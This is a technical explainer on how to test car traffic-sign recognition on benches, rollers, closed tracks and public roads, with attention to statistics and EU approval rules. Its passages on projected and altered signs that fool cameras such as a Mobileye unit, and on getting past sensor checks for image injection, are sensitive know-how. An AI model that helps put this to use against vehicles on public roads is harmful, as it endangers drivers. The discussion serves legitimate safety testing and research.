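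The published results are for still pictures of signs from the Polish road code. The camera recognized 82% of warning signs, 64% of prohibition signs, 53% of mandatory signs and 17% of information signs. These figures are a poor measure of accuracy, because the camera is designed to ignore some types, such as the sign that requires snow chains. The results are more useful as a list of the signs the camera supports, which a tester needs before interpreting a blank display.

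The stand can also play animations of a single approaching sign, which are used to find the speed at which recognition starts to fail. It can play videos of real roads too, after a person has labeled each sign so that a program can score the camera's output. The stand is mainly for teaching, and no published work compares its results with those from the same camera on a road.

A similar bench in Kraków holds a Mobileye 660, a retrofit camera. *Multisensory Testing Framework for Advanced Driver Assistant Systems* (2021) lists the signals the camera needs from the car, including its speed and the state of its indicators, brake lights and high beam. A program that simulates the car's CAN bus sends these signals, and a second CAN connection carries the camera's detections back.

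The researchers played a video with two speed-limit signs in a loop for half an hour and logged 408 sign detections. They used these to check their timing and don't say how many signs the video showed in total, so the 408 detections don't give a recognition rate. The bench's clock drifted by about 1 millisecond a minute against a reference clock. After correction, the two clocks agreed to within 3 milliseconds. A car at 108 km/h travels 9 centimetres in that time, so the tester can match each message almost exactly to a place on the simulated road.

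### A whole car on rollers

Testing the camera alone can't show what the driver would see, because the display rules and the map may be elsewhere in the car. *Vehicle in the Loop Testing of Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* describes how researchers at Széchenyi István University in Hungary ran a complete Lexus RX450h in front of a simulated road.

Much of the work was getting the car to run on a roller bench and restoring it afterwards. The researchers fastened the car to the bench, ran it in two-wheel drive and used the bench's motor to turn the other wheels at the same speed, since a difference between the axles could have activated the stability control. They put foam over the ultrasonic sensors, which might otherwise have made the car brake hard. The radar didn't need covering, because when its measurements did not fit a moving car, the Lexus recorded a fault and switched off emergency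 braking and adaptive cruise control. Afterwards, the researchers had to clear the fault and drive the car on a road to restore the system.

The picture came from IPG CarMaker, a program that simulates a car and its surroundings. The picture had to move at the speed of the rollers, but CarMaker calculates the simulated car's speed itself and doesn't accept a speed from outside. So the researchers sent the roller speed to the simulation through a microcontroller, compared the two speeds, and used the simulated accelerator and brake to keep them equal.

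The researchers placed a 75-inch television as close to the car as possible. The simulated road was straight, with limits of 30, 50, 60, 70 and 90 km/h and a final sign that ended the limit. With one television, the Lexus displayed all six signs correctly. With two, it repeatedly missed the 30 sign, which lowered its score to 83%, below the researchers' target of 90%. That sign was also the first on the road, so its position may have mattered more than its number. A run with the signs in a different order would help show which mattered more.

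Peszleg and colleagues also filmed a real road with an added camera. The signs on the television appeared in the same region of the image as the signs on the road, but moved across a smaller part of it. The researchers compared the images, not the car's responses. Because the Lexus was a production car, they assumed it could read these types of sign on the road.

Rautenberg, Piecha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing of ADAS Functions on a Steerable ViL Full Vehicle Test Bench*, ran a Ford Kuga on a more elaborate bench in Karlsruhe. The bench drives the wheel hubs directly and lets the front wheels steer. A second camera, identical to the car's own, films a screen in the luggage compartment, and simulated objects replace the radar's measurements on the car's network. Adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and sign recognition ran together. Such a bench could in principle show whether a misread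 sign changes the car's speed, though the researchers give no figures for sign recognition. They warn that functions may fail or not start when the car's signals look implausible, possibly because the car's body does not accelerate on the bench.

### Driving towards a projected sign

Testers can also drive a real car and simulate only the sign. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues put a portable projector on a tripod 2.5 metres from a white screen. They then drove a Renault Captur with a Mobileye 630 PRO straight towards the screen at about 25 km/h and read the result from the unit's display. Because the car was moving, the speed signal was genuine and the sign grew in the image as a real one would.

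They first checked that the unit recognized a sign in its true colours and then changed the colours. The unit accepted every version, including a black-and-white speed-limit sign, but rejected all seven wrong shapes, which ranged from a triangle to a star. *bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) reports the same result for colour in tests on a closed road, where the unit also accepted signs projected onto the leaves of a tree.

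They conclude that the unit identifies signs by their shape. It may also work from a greyscale image, as the S-CAM does, and a red ring and a dark green one can look alike in greyscale. The unit would then still reject wrong colours that change the pattern of light and dark.

The unit did not detect signs less than 16 centimetres across, and it detected larger ones from roughly 5 to 16 metres away. To be detected, a sign had to be visible for only a tenth of a second, or about two images at 20 images a second. Few studies have measured this time for a commercial unit, but the result may not hold for factory-fitted systems.

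The researchers also projected 21 speed limits, most of which do not exist on real roads. *MobilBye* concludes that the unit does not ignore such signs and reads them as similar real ones. Its results support this for only five: the unit displayed 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. It displayed the 5 limit correctly and showed nothing for the other 15 limits.

The main limit of this method is that projected images fade in daylight, so the projector, not the car, may be the cause of a miss at noon. In 20 drives for each hour of the day, projected signs worked at all hours but best in the evening and at night. The method also doesn't test the effect of a real sign's printed, reflective surface. Nassi and colleagues do not give the number of drives behind the colour and shape results.

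### Feeding image data in behind the lens

In all these set-ups, light from a picture enters the camera through its lens. A laboratory can instead disconnect the image sensor and send image data directly to the processor that analyses it. Marc Haselhoff of IPG Automotive, which sells equipment for this, told the conference organizer AutoSens that filming a screen works "surprisingly well" for many tests of basic function. He recommends sending the data directly when measuring performance, because this can reproduce the full contrast of sunlight and there is no screen to introduce faults.

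Production software makes injection difficult. A driver-assistance camera has to detect when its image sensor fails, so the processor checks the incoming data for errors. According to NI's *Closing a Critical Coverage Gap in ADAS/AD Camera Validation* (2023), the sensor may send each image with a counter, a record of the sensor's settings, and checksums, which are numbers that reveal corrupted data. If a tester simply plays a recording into the processor, these checks fail and the camera shuts down its functions.

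The usual solution is a special version of the software with the checks turned off, which Mobileye, Bosch and Continental all support, but this means the tested software differs slightly from the software in the car. NI sells an alternative that imitates the image sensor closely enough to pass the checks. The imitation also has to handle commands that the processor sends to the sensor, for example to adjust its sensitivity to light. Vector's *Injection of Virtual Images* describes a system that passes these commands back to the simulated camera and lists sign recognition among its uses.

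Injection is therefore mostly for carmakers, their suppliers and laboratories that work with them. An outsider would need the sensor's specifications, the right interface hardware, and either the special software or a way past the checks. Injection also bypasses the real lens and windscreen, so testers have to model their effects. *Autonomous Driving Monocular Camera Calibration Based on Camera Raw Data Injection* (2022) compared injected images with a real vehicle and found that the measured distances to stationary objects agreed by more than 90% on average in the nearest three lanes. That is encouraging for distance measurement, but it does not show that signs are as easy to read in injected images as on the road.

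### What can make a bench result false

**Brightness.** In the sunlight that Wang and colleagues measured on their car park roof, a white sign has a luminance of several thousand candelas per square metre, while an ordinary television reaches a few hundred. The camera can compensate with a longer exposure, but the screen still cannot reproduce the range between a bright sky and a sign in shadow. The tester should repeat some signs at two or three screen brightnesses and attribute any result that changes to the screen. A black screen will show whether room lamps reflect in it.

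**Flicker.** Many screens dim their backlight by switching it on and off rapidly. If the backlight flickers 201 times a second and the camera takes 20 short exposures a second, the picture seems to brighten and dim once a second. The Kraków researchers recommend a screen that refreshes at least twice as often as the camera takes pictures, and 60 times a second was enough for their camera. The camera may still capture the screen partway through changing from one picture to the next. Haselhoff warns that this can split an object into shifted pieces, and that slow pixels can leave a ghost of the previous picture. To check for these problems, the tester can film the screen with another camera at the same frame rate and a short exposure, then repeat the test at a different refresh rate.

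**Focus.** A car's camera has to see distant objects sharply, so a nearby screen may be blurred. For a lens focused at infinity, the width of the blur on the sensor is

blur = *f*² ÷ (*N* × *d*)

where *f* is the focal length, *N* the aperture number and *d* the distance to the screen. Take a 6 mm lens at f/2 and pixels 0.004 mm wide. A monitor 60 centimetres away gives a blur of 0.03 mm, or 7.5 pixels, which would make a distant sign unreadable. At 7 metres, the shortest distance in the Harman rig, the blur is less than one pixel. A corrective lens can solve the problem on a short bench. The tester can check the focus by finding the smallest sign that the camera reads on the bench and comparing it with the smallest it reads on a road, both measured as angles.

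The sign's size on the screen also matters. To represent a sign 60 centimetres wide and 60 metres away, the image on a screen 2 metres from the camera should be 2 centimetres wide. On a 75-inch 4K television, that is about 46 pixels. If the screen were only 60 centimetres from the camera, the image would be about 14 pixels wide, and a sharp camera might pick up the individual pixels.

A screen lacks depth, but this matters less for road signs than for pedestrians because signs are also flat. A single camera can estimate distance from perspective if it is at the point from which the program draws the scene. A camera with two lenses would instead measure the distance to the screen. If the CAN messages include the sign's position, the tester can compare it with the position in the simulation.

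The picture must move at the same speed as the rollers, or the car may display a limit at the wrong point. For example, a car with spatial memorization stores a sign 50 metres ahead and displays the limit after its wheels have covered 50 metres. If the rollers turn at 50 km/h while the picture moves at 45 km/h, the picture has then moved only 45 metres, and the display changes while the sign is still 5 metres away. To check for this, the tester can film the screen and the dashboard in one shot at two steady speeds. If the error in metres is the same at both, the picture and roller speeds probably differ by a fixed proportion. If the error grows with speed, a delay is probably the cause. Some delay may be normal for the car, so the tester needs a road drive for comparison.

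**Map position.** A car on rollers stays at the laboratory's address. If the street outside has a limit of 50 and the television shows a 90 sign, a car that combines camera and map data may display either limit. The simplest check is to run the car on a simulated road without signs, since any limit it displays must come from the map or from memory. The tester can then show a sign that contradicts that limit. AVL, which makes vehicle test benches, also offers a device that simulates satellite signals, so that the car's position can follow the simulated road. Peszleg and colleagues hope to test signs from other countries without travelling, but a car whose satellite position is in Hungary might interpret them by Hungarian rules.

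### Replaying a drive with a known result

Each of these checks tests for a single fault. To test the bench as a whole, the tester can drive a real route, record the road and the car's display, and play the recording back to the same car or camera. If the system responds differently than it did on the road, the bench is probably the cause.

A recording does not reproduce the road perfectly, though. Engineers compared how a Mobileye 630 performed on a track, in front of recorded video and in front of a simulated road. The simulation gave results closer to the track's than the video did, perhaps because the video had already passed through another camera. In both laboratory setups, the unit detected objects and gave collision warnings at shorter distances than on the track, and its response to the same picture varied. These tests did not concern signs, but a shorter detection distance would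 also give a car less time to read one.

The tester should compare the results sign by sign, because similar totals can hide differences. For example, if a car reads 36 of 40 signs on the road and 34 in the replay, the replay may have lost five signs that the car had read and gained three that it had missed. The results would then differ on eight signs, and the bench would have reproduced only one of the four errors. The route should include some signs that the car misreads, since a bench that reproduces only successes may be useless for studying failures. It should also include enough signs, because even if the bench and road results match on all 20 signs of a short route, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

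Bartholomew, Guenther and colleagues (2023), in *Prescan Extension Testing of an ADAS Camera*, first measured how much a Mobileye 6 camera's responses varied on a track as it approached dummy vehicles and pedestrians. They then showed the camera many more scenes on a screen in the laboratory, with rain and other changes, and looked for responses that were late or absent compared with the track results. The scenes that produced such responses became candidates for another track test. The same order would suit sign tests because it prevents the tester from mistaking ordinary variation for an effect of the sign.

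### What the rollers gain and lose

A roller bench lets the tester repeat the same approach to a sign in the same light. Rautenberg and colleagues note that lighting, reflections and movements of the car's body make every run on a track slightly different. If these stay constant, a tester can change one thing, such as the contrast of a sign, and be fairly sure that it caused any change in the result. Some tests hardly make sense outside a laboratory. *Methodology to Validate the Radiated Immunity of Sophisticated Automotive Autonomous Systems* describes a car on rollers in a radio-shielded room, where engineers increase a radio field until an error appears, and gives sign recognition as an example.

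The Hungarian researchers are inconsistent about whether laboratory tests can replace road tests. They write in their abstract that the laboratory does not replace final testing on public roads, but in their conclusion that it eliminates the need for expensive road or track tests. Their evidence supports the more cautious statement, because they tested one car with six signs on a straight road, without rain, glare or worn signs, and had no road result for comparison. Mazda, which has far more access to its own system, uses simulation to replace only part of its real-vehicle testing, according to Yamauchi.

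Repeatability can also make a false result look convincing. The Lexus's repeated failure to read the 30 sign rules out a random error but not a fault in the set-up. A few drives past a real 30 sign would show whether the car has trouble reading the sign itself or only its picture on two televisions.

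## Driving past placed signs on a closed track

On a closed track, the signs, the daylight and the car's movement are real, so the doubts about screens and rollers don't apply. The tester still chooses which signs the car passes and how fast it drives. However, each result requires a complete drive, so most published track tests include very few repeats.

IIHS's draft ISA protocol of June 2026 is a good model for the procedure. It uses clean, standard speed-limit signs, so a tester who wants to study worn or altered signs has to add checks. The June draft appears to be the latest version, but its numbers can change quickly. In June 2026, IIHS was already revising a whiplash test it had published six months earlier. Before copying the draft's numbers, a tester should check IIHS's *Future test programs and supplemental information*, where the institute posts drafts.

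### Choosing the site

IIHS uses a closed track so that nobody has to break a speed limit on a public road. The track has to be straight and flat, without bumps or potholes that would tilt the car's camera. It also has to be long, because in the fastest part of the test the car passes a 45 mph sign at up to 64 mph and holds that speed for 30 seconds, which takes about 860 metres.

Checking only which speed limit the car displays takes less space. For *Analysis of Market-Ready Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Cars* (2021), Babić, Babić and colleagues drove at 40 to 60 km/h on a 1.2 km road on a university campus in Zagreb. The car park roof that Wang and colleagues used was even smaller, but its 5 mph limit gave the cars much more time to read each sign than they would have on a road.

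Wang and colleagues also made sure their altered signs were not visible from any public road. Anyone who tests such signs should do the same and take them down afterwards, because passing cars could detect them too.

Before putting up any signs, the tester should drive the empty course to check whether the car already displays a speed limit from its map, its memory or signs outside the course.

### Placing the signs

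To test the display, IIHS places two speed-limit signs at least 500 feet (152 metres) apart, with the higher limit first. The car drives past both at the higher limit. With signs for 45 and 25 mph, the car would take at least 7.6 seconds to get from the first to the second.

This spacing keeps the two results separate. At 45 mph, a car that takes two seconds to change its display, the longest delay European rules allow, will be 40 metres past the first sign when the display changes. At that point, a camera that reads signs from 100 metres away would still not have read the second one.

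Putting the higher limit first makes errors easy to see. If the car misses the second sign, it will probably keep displaying the higher limit. On the next run, it arrives at the first sign still displaying the lower limit, so the tester can also see if it misses that sign. The tester should also do some runs with the signs in the opposite order, driving at the lower limit, in case the car is biased toward the lower of two limits.

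The American signs measure at least 61 by 76 centimetres and stand about 1.5 metres above the ground and 3.7 metres from the edge of the lane. In Zagreb, the signs were round, 60 centimetres across, and 30 to 75 centimetres from the edge of the road. If a camera sees 25 degrees to each side and the car is in the middle of its lane, a sign in the American position would start to leave the picture about 13 metres before the car reached it, and one in the Croatian position 5 or 6 metres before. The sign looks largest in the last part of the approach, so a tester should report its sideways distance as well as its size.

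### Checking the car and the unaltered signs

IIHS checks that the tyres are at the recommended pressure, the windscreen is clean and undamaged, the software is up to date and the car displays no relevant fault codes. The tester should also write down the software version, since an update between two sessions could change the results.

The car then has to read the unaltered signs, in the same positions and at the same speed as in the later runs. Babić and colleagues gave every car a practice run to make sure its TSR worked, then a scored run past unaltered signs. Repeating the scored run at the end of the session is useful. If the car no longer reads a sign it read at the start, the light or the camera may have changed, and the results in between are doubtful.

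### Keeping speed and light steady

IIHS switches adaptive cruise control off because a car that adapts its speed to the limit could slow down during the test. The driver holds the speed instead. In the tests of speeding warnings, the driver keeps the speedometer within a 4 mph band, such as 30 to 34 mph past a 25 mph sign.

Speedometers usually read slightly high, so two cars that both show 45 mph may be travelling at different speeds. Euro NCAP (2025), the European car-safety rating body, defines true speed and displayed speed separately in its truck protocol. A tester can record the true speed with a satellite receiver.

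IIHS tests only in daylight above 2,000 lux, with peak winds below 22.4 mph (10 metres a second) and no rain, snow, fog or smoke. If the car is driving toward the sun, the sun has to be at least 15 degrees above the horizon to limit glare.

These rules exclude the worst conditions but still allow very different lighting. A dull afternoon can exceed 2,000 lux, and direct midday sun can reach 100,000. Wang and colleagues kept the light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux by testing only on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 pm and checking with a light meter. A narrow range like this is better for comparing signs. The tester should record the light level and the direction of the sun for every run, because a sign's face is in shadow when the sun is behind it.

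### Recording the road and the display together

IIHS uses synchronized cameras to film the road ahead and every place where the car may show an alert, including the instrument panel, head-up display and centre console. The cameras' microphones record the warning sounds. A strip of measuring tape beside the speed-limit symbol shows the symbol's size.

In Zagreb, a researcher in the car wrote down what the display showed. Written notes can establish whether a sign was displayed, but a video also shows when. At 30 frames a second and 45 mph, the car moves 67 centimetres between frames, so the tester can tell to within about a metre where the car was when the display changed. A second person can also score the video of the display without knowing which sign the car was passing. This matters most for brief or flickering displays, where someone who expects an error may be more likely to see one.

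### Clearing the car's memory between runs

Many cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed it, so a sign from one run can affect the next. The IIHS draft has no separate step to prevent this, but it may not need one, because the car passes the same two signs on every run.

The risk is greater when the tester changes the signs. Suppose the driver approaches an unaltered stop sign, turns round before passing it, and returns after a helper has replaced it with an altered one. If the car doesn't recognize the altered sign, the display may still show the stop sign stored from the first approach, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the attack had failed.

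After each run, the tester should clear the car's memory of the sign by driving completely past it and leaving the area, as in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. The tester should change the sign only while the camera faces away. To check that the method works, the tester can occasionally drive past the spot with no sign there. If the display shows a sign, it is still in the car's memory.

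Restarting the car may be quicker, but the tester must first find out whether a restart clears the memory. One way is to show a sign to the parked car, hide it, restart the car and drive past the spot. The tester should also check that the speed-limit function is on after each restart. IIHS tests this separately by switching the function off, restarting the car and checking whether the function comes back on.

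### How 17 cars read the same signs

Babić and colleagues drove 17 cars from 14 brands past four speed-limit signs (50, 60, 90 and 100 km/h) and three no-overtaking signs. Distributors in Croatia lent the cars, 12 of which were built in 2020 and the others between 2014 and 2019. The signs were new and at least 100 metres apart. Each car passed every sign once in its unaltered form and once in each of eight altered versions, which gave 1,071 results.

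The researchers classified each result by whether the car displayed the correct sign, a wrong one or nothing. This only partly separates failures to detect a sign from failures to read it. A wrong limit on the display shows that the car found the sign and misread it, but a blank display does not show why the car failed.

| Version of the signs | Correct | Wrong | Nothing displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
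| Unaltered | 73.1% | 5.0% | 21.8% |
| Black border instead of red | 58.8% | 5.0% | 36.1% |
| Small changes to the symbols, first set | 20.2% | 26.9% | 52.9% |
| Small changes to the symbols, second set | 4.2% | 14.3% | 81.5% |
| Part of the symbol covered or mirrored | 33.6% | 3.4% | 63.0% |
| Half the sign covered (three versions) | 0–1% | 0–2% | 98–100% |
| Graffiti | 0% | 0–2% | 98–100% |

Unaltered signs produced blank results in 21.8% of passes, most of them probably because some cars don't support no-overtaking signs. Seven cars displayed none of the three no-overtaking signs, which accounts for 21 of the 26 blanks. Without those 21, the cars were correct in 87 of 98 passes, or 89%. The researchers found significant differences between the cars, but their test of the unaltered signs included the no-overtaking signs, so it partly measured which signs each car supports.

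Six of the 119 results (5%) were misreadings, all of them at the 90 and 100 signs and all from four cars. One car read a 90 sign as 30. No car misread a no-overtaking sign, so the misreading rate for speed-limit signs alone was higher, at six in 68 (8.8%). Ten of the 17 cars read all four speed limits correctly, four read three of them and three read only two.

These errors were probably not random. When the cars passed the same signs with black borders, five of the six misreadings recurred with the same car and sign. The car that made the sixth misreading displayed none of the signs with black borders.

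Four cars, including the one just mentioned, displayed none of the seven signs with black borders, although together they had read unaltered signs 19 times out of 28. The change made almost no difference to the other 13 cars, which read signs with black borders 70 times and unaltered ones 68 times. The fall in the average from 73% to 59% is therefore not typical of either group. Apparently some production systems need the red border, while others can do without it, like the retrofit unit that accepted signs in the wrong colours.

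Small changes to the symbols caused the most misreadings. Some made one speed limit look like another, such as a 60 that resembled an 80. The study has no results for human readers, so it's unclear how many of these signs a driver would have read correctly.

The newest of these cars are now about six years old, and all predate the EU's requirement for ISA in new models, which began in 2022. The 2023 and 2024 cars that Wang and colleagues tested read unaltered signs correctly in all 15 runs, but this is weak evidence of progress. With the older cars' 11% error rate on supported signs, they would still get all 15 right about one time in six. The tests also covered only two types of sign, at 5 mph.

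*Speed limit warning fail* (Hyde, 2026) reports that an MG ZS displayed the wrong limit one time in four in a study by Thatcham Research, the British insurers' research centre. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, every car in Thatcham's tests displayed limits that do not exist on British roads, such as 5, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham recommends that manufacturers filter out such limits for each market. A tester can check for a filter by placing a sign on the track with a limit not used in the car's market. If the car displays that limit, its software has no effective filter for it.

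### What repetition costs

Babić and colleagues drove each car past each version of a sign once. Wang and colleagues made three runs per sign. If a car could read both stop signs and speed limits, they tested it with 14 signs, two unaltered and 12 altered. This took more than two hours per car because they had to circle back after each run and change the signs by hand. They estimated that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, by which time the light would have changed completely.

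If 42 runs and 14 sign changes take two hours, and 420 runs and 14 sign changes take ten, then a run takes about 1.3 minutes and a sign change almost five. If the time had grown in proportion to the number of runs, the longer test would have taken 20 hours. The two-hour and ten-hour figures are both minimums, so these estimates are rough.

It is quickest to finish all the runs with one sign before putting up the next, but each sign is then tested in different light, so a tester cannot tell whether the sign or the light caused a difference in the results. Changing the sign after every run would solve this, but 420 runs would then take about 42 hours.

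A better compromise is to spread the work over several days. Five runs of every sign would take about 2.6 hours, which fits between 1 and 4 pm, and six afternoons give 30 runs per sign. The tester should reverse the order of the signs on alternate days, so that no sign always gets the later light, and compare each day's results before combining them.

Wang and colleagues also considered an indoor hall with controlled lighting. They knew of no earlier study of this kind that had used one, and it is unclear how well a hall would reproduce outdoor light.

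### What three identical results show

For every combination of car and sign, Wang and colleagues got the same result in all three runs. They argue that further statistics are unnecessary because the usual tests divide by the standard deviation, which is zero here.

But an absence of variation in three runs does not show that the car always responds in the same way. If a car misreads a sign in one pass out of five, it will still read it correctly three times in a row 51% of the time. The binomial distribution gives an exact limit without using the standard deviation. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

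*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For three runs, the limit is 1 − 0.368, or 63%. The table gives the limit for other numbers of runs and the driving time per sign, at 1.3 minutes a run.

| Runs, all without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Driving time for one sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 minute |
| 3 | 63% | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 26% | 13 minutes |
| 30 | 9.5% | 38 minutes |
| 59 | 5% | 1¼ hours |
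| 299 | 1% | More than 6 hours |

Each of the 28 combinations in which the attack never worked could therefore have a true success rate as high as 63%. By the same calculation, the two attacks that worked every time could have a true success rate as low as 37%.

Wang and colleagues also make a better argument, that three runs contain more than three observations because the software gets many chances to read the sign during each approach. This is a good point about the two attacks that worked, because the car had to miss the stop sign throughout a 22-second approach in all three runs. It is much weaker for the other 28 attacks, where the car may have read the sign only once per approach and the attack may have come close to working.

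Many of these results would also plausibly repeat. Most of the misreadings in Zagreb did, and the signs that misled the car in the Harman test did so on almost every lap. But three runs are too few to show whether a sign misleads a car every time or almost every time.

Pooling the results doesn't solve the problem. The 28 combinations add up to 84 runs without a successful attack, which would give an upper limit of 3.5% on the average success rate, but one combination could be far above that. If one attack worked 60% of the time and the other 27 never did, the average would be 2.1%, and there would still be a 6% chance of seeing no success in 84 runs. The significance tests that Wang and colleagues report have the same limitation, because they concern the overall rate of 6.67%, and none of the 30 combinations had a result near that rate.

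IIHS also asks for three repeats, which could mean three runs or four. It will decide on the rating scale after a first round of tests. If a car had to be correct in all three runs, one that reads the signs correctly 80% of the time would pass about half the time, and one that reads them correctly 95% of the time would fail about one time in seven. Three runs are therefore enough to identify a car that cannot read the signs at all, but too few to rank two fairly good cars reliably.

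Three runs are more useful for showing that an alteration has an effect. Suppose a car reads an unaltered sign in all three runs and an altered sign in none of another three. If the alteration made no difference, the chance that all three failures would fall on the altered sign is one in 20. That is reasonable evidence for a single planned comparison, but with 30 comparisons a few such results could occur by chance.

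A tester with one afternoon should therefore make three runs with every sign and then concentrate on one or two. Another 27 runs with the same sign would take about 35 minutes, short enough for the light to stay fairly steady. If the tester uses the first results to choose which sign gets the extra runs, they should calculate its failure rate from the new runs only.

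## Measuring accuracy on public roads

IIHS tests a car's speed-limit display with two signs on a closed track. On public roads, a car passes many different signs in one drive, among lorries, trees, exits and roadworks, so only a road test can show how often it displays the correct limit in ordinary driving. However, the tester cannot control the signs or the light, and has to work out the correct limit for every part of the route.

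### Building the test

The mix of roads on a test route can change a car's score. Suppose a car displays the correct limit over 98% of the distance on motorways and 80% in towns. On a route that is 90% motorway and 10% urban, it scores 96.2%. On a route that is half motorway and half urban, it scores 89%. A tester should fix the share of each road type in advance and report a separate score for each.

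Sign designs, default speed limits and the quality of digital maps also differ between countries, so a good score in Germany is weak evidence that a system will do well in Poland.

Establishing the ground truth takes the most work. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) defines the speed limit as the highest legal speed for the vehicle at that place and time and in those circumstances. A list of the signs along the route is not enough because some limits are implied or conditional, and a 30 zone continues past junctions where no sign repeats it. The tester can film the road, mark where each limit begins and ends, and look up the law where the signs don't make the limit clear. Relying only on a digital map is risky because the car may use the same map. If the stored limit is out of date, the car's error counts as correct.

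According to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*, the organization fits every model it tests with lidar, radar and cameras to establish the ground truth. Such a reference can be wrong. If it is wrong over 2% of the distance, a car that is always right scores only 98%. If the reference camera and the car's camera misread a faded sign in the same way, the error doesn't show up in the results. Testers should therefore check the video wherever the car and the reference disagree, and at a random sample of places where they agree.

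The tester films the display and the road together, as on a track, and records the car's position with a satellite receiver. At 108 km/h, a position error of 5 metres causes a timing error of a sixth of a second, which is small compared with the two seconds that the European rules allow for a new limit to appear on the display.

Some cars display the speed limit only when the driver is speeding, so a tester on public roads needs either a setting that keeps it visible or a reading from the car's CAN bus. Euro NCAP avoids this problem by requiring cars to show the limit at all times.

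### Scoring by distance and by event

The tester can now score each stretch of road and each change of limit. Euro NCAP uses both scores:

distance-based accuracy = distance with the correct limit displayed ÷ total distance

event-based accuracy = events handled correctly ÷ total events

Accuracy can be scored by distance or by event, where an event is usually a change in the legal limit. Suppose a car drives 100 km with 40 changes of limit. It displays 30 of the new limits on time and each of the other 10 limits 200 metres late. The display is wrong for 10 × 200 metres, or 2 km, so the car scores 98% by distance. It displayed 30 of the 40 changes on time, so it scores 75% by event.

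Other errors can produce a very different pair of scores on the same route. In the table, a new limit counts as on time if it appears within two seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time.

| What goes wrong in 100 km with 40 changes | Distance with a wrong limit | Accuracy by distance | Accuracy by event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten changes shown 200 m late | 2 km | 98% | 75% |
| Ten changes shown 20 m late, at 50 km/h | 0.2 km | 99.8% | 100% |
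| One change missed, and the old limit shown for 25 km | 25 km | 75% | 97.5% |
| Five false limits, each shown for 100 m | 0.5 km | 99.5% | 80% |

The last row depends on what counts as an event. Euro NCAP counts any change in the display as well as changes in the legal limit, so a false limit would presumably create two extra events, one when it appears and one when it disappears. Five false limits would add ten failed events to the 40 correct ones, for a score of 40 out of 50. If the tester counted only changes in the legal limit, the same car would score 100% by event, and a motorway exit sign that briefly put 60 on the display would not affect that score.

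Distance-based accuracy shows how much of the drive is spent with a wrong limit on the display. This is useful for a system that warns about speeding, since a wrong limit can cause false warnings or suppress real ones for as long as it is displayed. But a long road without signs raises the score. If the car in the first row drives another 100 km of motorway with one unchanging limit, its score rises from 98% to 99%, although it hasn't had to read anything new.

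Event-based accuracy measures how the system performs when it has to respond to a sign, which is also when a driver may need to brake or cruise control may change the car's speed. However, a limit that appears a second too late counts the same as one that never appears, and the choice of tolerance can turn many failures into successes.

A tester should therefore report both scores, along with the length of each error and the displayed limit, since neither formula distinguishes a limit that is too high from one that is too low.

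### The European approval tests

Manufacturers need approval before they can sell a type of car in the EU, and the European Commission sets three tests for the part of ISA that determines and displays the speed limit. A technical service, a testing organization designated by an approval authority, carries out the tests.

The first test uses at least three different numerical speed-limit signs, including an electronic one. The technical service chooses the signs and places them on a track or a public road. The car drives past each sign faster than the limit shown, and has to display that limit within two seconds of passing the sign. The car's map must not contain the signs' positions when the test begins, because the test is meant to check that the car can detect temporary signs, such as those at roadworks. The Commission accepts live information from other vehicles as an alternative to a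 camera.

The second test covers at least three implicit signs, which set a limit without stating it, such as a sign that ends an earlier limit. The car again has two seconds. The technical service may use existing signs and combine this test with the road drive, which it may not do with the first test. For all the other signs in the EU's catalogue, the manufacturer uses documents to show compliance. The technical service may therefore watch the car pass as few as six placed or selected signs, and the Commission doesn't require repeated passes.

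The third test is a 400 km drive on public roads in the EU. The route must start and end at the same point, and stretches repeated in the same direction don't count. Urban roads, other non-motorway roads, and motorways or similar fast roads must each make up at least a quarter of the distance, and at least 15% of the distance must be driven in darkness. The car passes if it determines the correct speed limit over at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each type of road.

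A car can be wrong for 40 of the 400 km and still pass. It can be wrong for 20 of the 100 km in towns if it is right for at least 93.3% of the other 300 km. Because each road type has a minimum of 80%, a car that scores below that in towns fails however well it does on motorways.

Some national limits depend on conditions such as the weather or the time of day. The scoring allows a car that can't take these into account to use the limit for the most common conditions. In France, for example, the motorway limit is 130 km/h, or 110 in rain, so a car that displays 130 in the rain can score as correct.

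The rules on timing are much looser than in the tests with placed signs. The technical service has to check that the car adopts each new limit at a "reasonable distance" before or after the point where it applies, but the Commission gives no figure. The car in the worked example could pass with a score of 98% if the technical service considered 200 metres reasonable.

The technical service and the manufacturer may agree to stop the drive after 300 km if the running score has varied by no more than 5% over the last 50 km. A car can meet this condition despite many errors in those 50 km, because the running score covers the whole drive and so changes slowly. Suppose a car is right for 95% of the first 250 km and then wrong for 17.5 km, or 35%, of the next 50 km. Its running score falls from 95% to 90%. If the 5% means percentage points, the test can end there with a pass.

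The manufacturer agrees the route with the technical service and the approval authority. They must choose roads on which the result depends on the system's performance rather than on "an extreme route choice". This protects the manufacturer from a route made up of exceptionally difficult junctions, but it also makes difficult places easier to leave out. The technical service can accept the manufacturer's own data for some portions of the test. The drive can take place entirely in one country, but the manufacturer has to identify difficult situations in the rest of the EU and document how the system deals with them.

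### Where ISA is compulsory

These rules have applied to new types of car in the EU since July 2022 and to all new cars there since July 2024. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) says that ISA also became mandatory in the UK in July 2024. This appears to be wrong for Great Britain. In a statement for the EU deadline, *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*, the British motoring organization RAC said that cars sold in the UK did not need ISA. Northern Ireland may be an exception because it still follows many EU rules on goods, and British law may have changed since 2024.

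Many British cars have ISA anyway. The RAC expected manufacturers to leave it in because removing it would raise production costs. But the EU's road test must take place in the EU, where limits are in km/h, and its catalogue covers the signs of EU member states. EU approval is therefore little evidence of how well a car reads British signs in miles per hour.

### Euro NCAP's longer route

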